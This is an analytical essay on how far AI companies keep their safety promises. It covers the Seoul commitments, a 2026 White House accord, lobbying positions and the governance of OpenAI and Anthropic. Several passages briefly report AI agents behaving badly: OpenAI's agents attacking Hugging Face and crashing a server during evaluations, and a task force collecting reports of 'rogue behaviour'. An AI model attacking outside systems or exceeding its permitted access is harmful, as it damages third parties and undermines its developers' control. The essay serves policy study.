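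How much a company stood to lose by keeping a promise explains most of the rest. Companies had little to lose from the promises they kept in full, except for Anthropic's military limits. Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. A long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers, while refusing the Pentagon certainly put a small contract at risk and possibly much more. That difference may be enough to explain why it dropped one promise and kept the other.

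But Anthropic repeated its refusal after Hegseth had announced the ban on military contractors doing any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power, are all military contractors, so the ban could have shut the company down if applied literally. Anthropic believed the ban was illegal and may have expected it to be narrowed, as it was within a week. Even so, the repeated refusal is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to bear a loss than anything in its record on advertising or pausing.

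## Promises made jointly to governments, and positions on regulation

Anthropic acted alone when it refused the Pentagon, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department during the dispute. A company that makes a costly promise by itself always risks being undercut. One remedy is for competitors to make the same promise together.

### What a joint pledge adds

A joint pledge gives every signatory the same text and usually the same deadline, so outsiders can compare companies without first deciding whose wording was stricter. The government that received the pledge can ask what happened and threaten legislation. A company that expects its rivals to keep the promise can also worry less about losing ground by keeping it.

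Suppose an outside audit delays each new model by a month. A company that waits loses 10 if its rival also waits, and 50 if the rival doesn't, because customers leave for the rival. A company that promised alone gains 50 by skipping the audit. If both have promised and the rival keeps its word, a company that skips the audit saves the 10 and wins some of the rival's customers. If those customers are worth 15, it gains 25 by breaking the promise. An expected penalty and loss of reputation worth 30 would be enough to make a company keep the joint promise, but not a promise it made alone.

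But if the rival's customers are worth 45, the gain rises to 55 and the joint promise is the harder one to keep. Joint pledges work best when companies are more afraid of falling behind than eager to get ahead. Each company also needs a way to see whether the others are complying.

Companies also have less admirable reasons to sign. A pledge may lead a government to delay a law, and a text that every competitor can accept is unlikely to require much. Breaking a joint promise can also do less harm to a company's reputation, since a company that misses a deadline along with nine others attracts little attention.

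### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral, along with China's Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised the British and South Korean governments that it would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

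The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It had to explain how the company would check whether a model was near a threshold and what the company would do if the model crossed one. Signatories also had to assign responsibility and resources internally and explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks. They could withhold details that would increase danger or reveal sensitive commercial information.

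In the extreme case, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. This commitment has no exception for what competitors do, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote such exceptions into their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026. A company that relied on one of these changes to release a model above its threshold would break the pledge it signed in Seoul, unless it moved the threshold first. No signatory has announced that it had a model whose risks it couldn't reduce below the thresholds, so this part of the pledge is "not yet tested".

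The promise to publish had a known deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and the South Korean company Naver published one later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. Five companies are unlikely to have finished in the same ten days by chance, so the deadline probably made them publish sooner, and some might not have published at all without it.

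xAI published a draft on 10 February. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, and published a full framework on 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline. The verdict is "kept late".

The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen companies on its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect the quality of a framework as well as whether the company published it. The group found that risk thresholds were vague at every company, including those that had met the deadline. A coder should therefore use the count of ten rather than the grades, because a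 company that published a mediocre framework on time still kept its promise to publish one.

Four more companies signed after the summit, including Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, which both published frameworks. By early 2026, twelve of the twenty signatories had one, including ten of the original sixteen. The number had hardly changed since the spring of 2025, so most of the companies that missed the deadline still had not published a framework a year later. Any that publish now may be responding to new laws rather than to what they signed in Seoul.

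### The White House accord

Six companies made another joint promise on 29 September 2026, this time to the US president, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed it with Donald Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord's name is broader than it sounds, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for all AI.

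The accord has four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking other systems.
2. Set up an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
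3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

A recorder should copy from the signed text, because news reports quote the part about hacking differently. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), quotes a promise that models will not access systems "in unintended ways". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* has "in intended ways", which would forbid models from accessing systems in the ways their developers want.

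Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump, described "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the earlier condition for keeping a promise, the only penalty left is damage to reputation. Trump argued that this would be enough because the companies' futures were at stake and they would be "policing each other". But unless the auditors' reports are shared, competitors are no better able than the public to see whether a company's internal controls work.

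A government can also make a voluntary pledge more credible by threatening to pass a law if the pledge fails. The accord leaves room for one: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). But earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Read the deal*, 2026). A company that heard both statements had little reason to fear a federal law if it did nothing.

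Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg had kept his distance from calls to slow AI development, and the accord doesn't include one. Amodei, who had made the best-known of those calls, signed it but told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". His signature is therefore poor evidence that he thinks the four steps are sufficient.

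Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. This leaves the signatories less protected against being undercut, though the effect is smaller because they were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form or had previously promised them, according to Associated Press. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, probably gives up even less by signing than the companies whose main product is a model.

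### From four steps to dated indicators

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to oversee it, which began work in mid-October by telling companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour. On 3 December, the task force met all six signatories and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026) sets out five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. For each one, the table lists what an outsider could look for.

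| Commitment | Date | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | The name of its head, and whom that person reports to |
| External auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, who pays it and what it may inspect |
| Roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | A public document with a date for each control |
| Minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | The standards, or the auditor's confirmation that they are in force |
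| Board committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting and the names of the members |

All five promises are "not yet tested". The deadlines make four of them level 4 promises, which anyone can judge within two months. The board meeting is only a stated plan (level 3), because the White House said the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee met in March could say that it had aimed for January.

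Only the roadmap has to be announced, so a company could hire an auditor on 30 December without telling anyone. A researcher relying on public documents would then score it zero, as happened to many companies in the study of the 2023 White House commitments. The task force could prevent this by publishing a list of the six auditors in January.

As Stan points out, the companies also agreed when to hire the auditors but not when the audits must be finished. A company could satisfy the December wording by hiring an auditor on time, even if the auditor never sees the controls. That would defeat the accord's stated purpose of finding out whether the controls work, and the right verdict would be "Kept in letter only". Coders should now set a date for checking this, before they know how any company has done. The end of June 2027 would give the auditors six months.

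So far the signatories have mostly agreed to do things later. The Reuters report on the December meeting doesn't name an auditor for any of them or credit any with a finished step. What each has done in related areas since signing is uneven:

- **Anthropic** let METR publish its two reviews on 5 November. They dealt with the speed-up of its research and not with its internal controls, but Anthropic could extend the arrangement to those.
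- **OpenAI** said in early October that it was disclosing more incidents. It had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, but on the day before the accord, so the accord can't take credit.
- **Meta** reported in October that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its own framework. Its own staff testing a model is part of the first step and does nothing for the third.
- **Google**, **Nvidia** and **SpaceX** have the December dates to their names, and for now a coder should record only those.

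Whether the public learns the outcome depends a good deal on the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and answers to a president who opposes new AI rules and told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models. The government's specialists work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials there were asked in November to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A White House declaration in February that all six companies have complied would be weaker evidence than six published audit reports, because the White House also wants the accord to look successful.

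### What Altman and OpenAI have said about regulation

The companies that sign pledges also tell legislators which laws they would accept. A leader controls what the company asks for, not whether a law passes, so a position on regulation is a statement of intent about lobbying. The test is whether the company supports an actual bill that does what its leader recommended.

On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also recommended independent audits. Eight days later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI Act, then withdrew the remark within two days. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk.

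In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and audits from developers of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. That was consistent with Altman's proposal for a federal licensing agency. But in March 2025 the company asked the federal government to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership instead of licensing.

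When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed" prior approval process like the EU's. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". "Heavy-handed" was Cruz's word, and someone can oppose heavy-handed approval and still want a lighter kind. But Altman did not renew his proposal to require companies to get a licence before building a powerful model, which is a form of prior approval. He asked for a single, light federal framework.

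In 2026 OpenAI changed direction again and sent a letter asking California to strengthen its law on frontier AI. Two years earlier, it had opposed a stricter bill in the state.

The best verdict on the 2023 licensing proposal is "silently lapsed". OpenAI never announced that it had given up on licensing, and Congress never voted on a licensing law that would have forced the company to take a side. Altman's answer to Cruz comes close to a reversal, but the wording of the question leaves too much doubt to call it one.

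### Anthropic over the same years

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman proposes federal licences | Amodei asks the Senate for mandatory testing and audits |
| 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | Asks for changes to SB 1047, then says its benefits probably outweigh its costs |
| 2025 | Altman calls heavy-handed prior approval "disastrous" | Opposes a ten-year ban on state AI laws; endorses California's SB 53 |
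| 2026 | Asks California to strengthen its law | Gives $20 million to a group that backs AI safeguards |

Anthropic has been steadier, but it also became more cautious when a law was close. In July 2024 it asked California legislators to amend a bill so that the state could not punish companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of its requests, but Anthropic still stopped short of endorsing the bill. A year later it fully endorsed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety policies, as Anthropic already did. Anthropic may believe in this rule, but its support doesn't prove that it does, because the rule burdens its competitors more.

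### Changed circumstances or a distant law

OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about regulation as the facts changed. In 2023 the United States had a comfortable lead in AI, and requiring licences seemed unlikely to end it. By May 2025, DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers were close behind, and a new administration wanted speed. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and The Straits Times cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A sincere person could have wanted strict rules in 2023, lighter ones in 2025 and stricter ones again in 2026.

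Critics say companies support regulation most warmly when no law is near. Nobody had drafted a licensing law when Altman proposed one to senators, so he could win their goodwill without taking on any obligation. The EU's law was close at the time, and OpenAI lobbied to soften it. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 a week before the bill's final votes.

This second reading explains 2023 and 2024 better. Altman praised licensing and threatened to leave Europe within nine days, and nothing changed in the world in that time to explain the difference. The reading explains later events less well. No approval law was near in May 2025 either, so Altman could have repeated his proposal without risk, yet he argued against the idea. He may have been giving each audience what it wanted, since the senators of 2023 were worried about AI and the committee of 2025, which Cruz chaired, was worried about China.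 The letter to California is even harder for the critics to explain, because the state's legislature has already passed one law on frontier AI and could act on the request.

Support for "regulation" in general should therefore count for very little in a forecast, whoever expresses it. Support for a numbered bill should count for much more if the bill can still pass and, as written, would burden the company. OpenAI's letter falls between the two. It would count for more if OpenAI backed the text of a specific amendment and sent someone to Sacramento to testify for it.

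Political donations are a useful check on stated positions because they cost more than testimony. Brockman, who signed the September accord for OpenAI, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation. The donation was personal, and the couple may have had other reasons to give. But a legislator trying to predict what the company will do when a bill reaches the floor should consider its leaders' donations as well as the accord.

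## Charters, boards and trusts as ways to bind a company

The accord that six companies signed in September calls for each to have a board committee oversee repairs to its safety controls. OpenAI and Anthropic already had internal bodies with more power than such a committee. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but concludes that all three still settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Whether she is right about OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what their safeguards have been able to stop.

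### Four questions for an internal safeguard

A safeguard inside a company may be a founding document, a committee with a veto or a share with extra votes. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Who can amend it?
2. Who can see a breach?
3. Who can act on one?
4. What does a breach cost?

The first thing to check is who can amend a rule, because a company that can rewrite it whenever it likes never has to break it. The chance of enforcement is the chance that somebody with the power to act learns of a breach, multiplied by the chance that they then act. An overseer who hears of only one breach in ten, and acts on nine in ten of those, will act on 9% of all breaches.

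### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In its Charter, published in 2018, it wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

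This is a level 4 promise, but its conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, whether it is careful enough and how close it is to AGI. The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. As long as OpenAI's leaders believe that, they can say that no rival is about to build AGI before them, however close Anthropic or Google comes.

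In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without repeating the Charter's promise. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is a prediction about cooperation and doesn't require anyone to stop competing. He also promised to be open about when and why the principles change. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September, so the verdict on the promise is "not yet tested".

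For the Charter's first seven years, OpenAI could amend it alone. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its for-profit company would publish the Charter, which describes the principles the company will use. But the agreement identifies the Charter by its web address, which could mean the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI later puts on the page. The list of changes that require advance notice does not mention the Charter. Anyone relying on the promise should archive the page.

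### The profit cap and the dismissal of Altman

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit that could take outside money but limited investors' returns. A cap reduces the gain from breaking a promise but not the penalty. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and can receive at most $10 billion. An investor who already expects to receive the full $10 billion has little reason to press for a risky release, even one that would double the company's value, because it would add nothing to their return. The cap has very little effect on an investor who expects to receive less than that.

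OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the new company, and in November 2023 it used its strongest power by dismissing Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, so the dismissal did not test the Charter. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He returned as chief executive on 22 November, five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

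Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that the episode confirmed OpenAI had been "a Microsoft satellite" since Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019. Microsoft certainly made the threat to leave believable, but the employees were the ones threatening to leave. The board had seen something that alarmed it, and nobody could legally overrule its vote. It lost because enforcing its decision would have emptied the company of staff. A board considering a similar step today has to ask what the staff will do, which no charter can determine.

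### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI had tied its hands, as in Fearon's model, but the commitment was to its investors. It now faced a financial penalty for keeping its old structure and no penalty of similar size for abandoning it.

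The plan followed in December. As Wikipedia summarises it, the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), remove the cap and leave the nonprofit's control. In return, the nonprofit would receive shares to fund separate charitable work, for instance in science and education. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment and that it would serve the mission better.

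Former employees objected, and an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The attorneys general could do so because OpenAI was a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024 after hearing that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal.

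In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. The office has an interest in taking credit, but its claim is plausible because OpenAI had strong financial reasons to go ahead with the change and no court had told it to stop. OpenAI did not concede that its critics were right about the law. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, it wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the legal arguments against it failed on a fair account of the facts (OpenAI, 2025).

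The December plan counts as "openly revised before it was tested". Unlike most revisions in this record, this one moved the company back towards its older promise.

OpenAI removed the profit cap in the final restructuring, while it was still losing billions of dollars a year, so the cap had probably never limited anybody's return. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this timing, because the cap had helped to reassure people in 2019 and would have begun to limit returns only once OpenAI became extremely profitable.

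### The terms set by California and Delaware

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the new PBC, Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives the foundation alone the power to appoint the company's directors. Gioino writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control", but 74% is the share of the company that the foundation doesn't own.

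Public benefit corporation (PBC) status binds a company less than the name suggests. Directors must consider the interests of people other than shareholders, but Claims Journal (2026) notes that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the company's benefits and harms. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the public cannot. PBC status protects directors who want to put the mission first, but it does little to make other directors do so.

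OpenAI's firmer obligations come from the terms it accepted so that the attorneys general would not object. The table lists the main terms from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's terms are nearly the same.

| Term | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | In the company's charter; critics doubt that it guides conduct |
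| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one within the company's own risk thresholds | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings | Zico Kolter is chair |
| Within a year, one more director sits only on the foundation's board | Paul Christiano, appointed 9 September 2026 |
| The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | None by early September; the first year ended in late October |
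| The foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or its control | No known occasion |

These terms are much harder to amend than the Charter was. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the restructuring, but he can still go to court later.

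The company could still get out of these commitments. California would have three weeks' notice to object to a change, but it has no veto and would have to persuade a judge to block it. The foundation can also give up its Class N stock, a decision the agreement leaves to the foundation's own board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 suggest a slightly different complaint, that the nonprofit tried to use its control once and failed.

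### Compliance after a year

In early September, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the terms. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed" compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It judged three potentially noncompliant, one partly compliant and one uncertain, and said it was too early to judge the other two. Christiano's appointment settled one of those within days.

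The eight presumptions are the most useful result for a forecaster, because they show that outsiders can't see whether OpenAI is keeping to 40% of the terms. The attorneys general can see more, since senior people from the company must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, but nothing about those meetings is public.

#### Two boards with nine directors in common

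Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Christiano. A majority takes six votes, so if both of them wanted the foundation to overrule the company, they would need four of the directors who sit on both boards to join them.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, calls this arrangement a structural conflict of interest and says it was never realistic to expect such a board to put the mission ahead of profits. It also reports that about two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

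OpenAI can fairly defend the overlap between the two boards. The agreement called for two directors who sit only on the foundation's board, and OpenAI now has two. The agreement also lets the company's board decide which of its members are independent, and Altman is the only member who works for the company. Jennings, who negotiated for a year, said the result "requires primacy for safety and security". The campaigners are therefore objecting mostly to terms that two attorneys general accepted, and a coder should not count the overlap as a breach. The directors' private interests are a separate concern, because they affect how willing the directors would be to act on a breach.

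#### The missing word "safely"

The campaigners also say that OpenAI quietly took safety out of its mission. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Gioino reports that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but in the texts she reprints, it appears only in those for 2022 and 2023. The older ones do mention "safe" AI technology.

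"Quietly dropped" accurately describes the change to the tax form but is misleading about the mission as a whole. OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and the Charter had used the short version since 2018. Even Not For Private Gain rates this term compliant, because the mission has not changed since the restructuring.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission includes it. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters partly addresses his concern, and it is more specific than "safely" was. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security. The removal of the phrase about financial return may matter more, because that phrase applied directly to cases where money and mission conflict.

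#### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said other releases had slipped because the committee asked for more data, and nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal oversight has changed the company's actions. Its weight is uncertain because Kolter gave no public details of the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the delays may have come before the agreement with the attorneys general.

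The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about any of this. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it has its own staff.

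Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". If other directors share that view, few of them will expect the foundation to intervene. But California's attorney general, an outside official with the power to act, has opened an investigation into the attack.

### What Musk v. Altman decided

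Musk sued in August 2024 to enforce OpenAI's founding mission, alleging that Altman and Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and turned it into an $800 billion business that abandoned the charity's purpose. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed both claims as untimely, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

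Lawyers for both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". But Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, which concerned timing. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said he believed Musk would have won on the charitable trust claim, which nobody can now check.

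Molo also said he planned to appeal. The judge doubted his chances because the date when the deadline to sue passed was a question of fact. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". No appeal filing or ruling had been reported in the news by early December, but the court's docket is the place to check before treating the judgment as final.

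The dispute over timing shows why a donor is badly placed to enforce a promise like this. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so it would be too late if that period had started before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. He replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. When a mission changes in small steps, the company can answer an early lawsuit by saying that it hasn't broken its promise yet, and a donor who waits may miss the deadline.

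The attorneys general had advantages over Musk. They could step in before the restructuring happened, and OpenAI wanted their agreement to proceed. They also didn't compete with OpenAI, whereas Musk owned xAI and had to answer the charge that he was suing to damage a rival. Ordinary members of the public, for whose benefit the charity exists, could only write to the attorneys general and ask them to act.

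The trial should not change a coder's verdict on any of OpenAI's founding promises. The lawsuit was more useful as a source of information, producing Kolter's testimony about the delays and much of what is known about Altman's holdings.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

No charity has ever controlled Anthropic, so no attorney general has the role there that Jennings had at OpenAI. The company is a public benefit corporation, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how it added a trust to that structure. The trustees hold special Class T stock, which originally let them elect a growing number of directors and now lets them elect a majority of the board.

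The S-1 of October 2026 added a counterweight. Once the company sells shares to the public, it will have five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
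| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

#### Who can overrule whom

The trust has the advantage on questions that go to the board. A board majority can normally replace a chief executive, so directors chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss Amodei. These directors wouldn't take orders from the trustees, but the trustees can remove them.

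Anthropic's founders decide the questions that go to stockholders, and their single share also elects every director whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel" and warns that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders own about 240 million shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company, based on the filing's figure of 846.8 million shares for about 5%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and they would keep the controlling vote after doing so.

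Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust when they act together. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A votes. That would give the decision to investors, whom the structure otherwise keeps from deciding anything. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust's relative power should grow as founders leave.

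#### The case for the arrangement

The founders' share protects Anthropic's promises from shareholders. If growth slowed, an outside investor might want to put ads in Claude or drop the limits on military use, but could not force either change. The share also delays what Patell and Guest call a type shift, because the people who made the promises keep control as long as at least three of them stay.

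The trust is a check on Anthropic's founders. Its members don't profit when Anthropic does, so they have less to gain from breaking a promise than anyone else with power over the company. They also have a say over outside reviews under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives them a way to learn of problems.

The founders' ability to overrule the trust can also be a strength. Trustees can be wrong or come under pressure from a government, and few people would want a handful of trustees to have unchecked power over a company this important. Requiring the founders to win the employees' support is a reasonable test, especially if staff joined because of the safety mission.

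#### The case against it

Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust when they agree, so it is strongest when they are divided. They are most likely to agree when keeping a promise would threaten the company's survival. Both groups own a great deal of Anthropic's stock, so an employee who has to choose between a trustee's concern and a large part of their savings has a financial interest in the outcome.

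The trust's record gives little reason to expect it to confront management. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the pause commitment, and the company still removed its general duty to pause. The trustees may well have agreed with the change, but their right to be consulted did not let them veto it. Outsiders know of no decision in which the trustees have overruled management.

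The trust's membership is another weak point. The S-1 says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. One of its five seats is empty, and the others are held by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". These trustees could probably recognise a conflict of interest or a reckless financial decision, but they might have to rely on the company's own staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

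On balance, the structure protects the company's promises well against investors, but its protection against the founders is fairly weak. A promise that Amodei and his colleagues want to keep is safer than it would be at an ordinary listed company. If they stop wanting to keep it, the trust can slow them down, but nobody knows whether the trustees would try.

### Safeguards that have changed a decision

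Charity law has the clearest effect on record. Two attorneys general examined OpenAI's restructuring plan, and the nonprofit kept control that the company had proposed to end. The attorneys general could see the plan in advance and go to court, and OpenAI could have lost its restructuring if they objected. No other safeguard at either company has had all three advantages.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes next. It has caused two delays, though their importance is unknown. The old board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only five days.

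Several safeguards have no track record. OpenAI has never had to act on its commitment to help a safer rival. No court has applied the rule that its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the foundation has not publicly used its Class N stock to remove a director. At Anthropic, neither the trust's majority nor the founders' share has been tested against determined opposition. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was costly, but Amodei announced it, and nothing public suggests that the trustees or the company's legal form were decisive.

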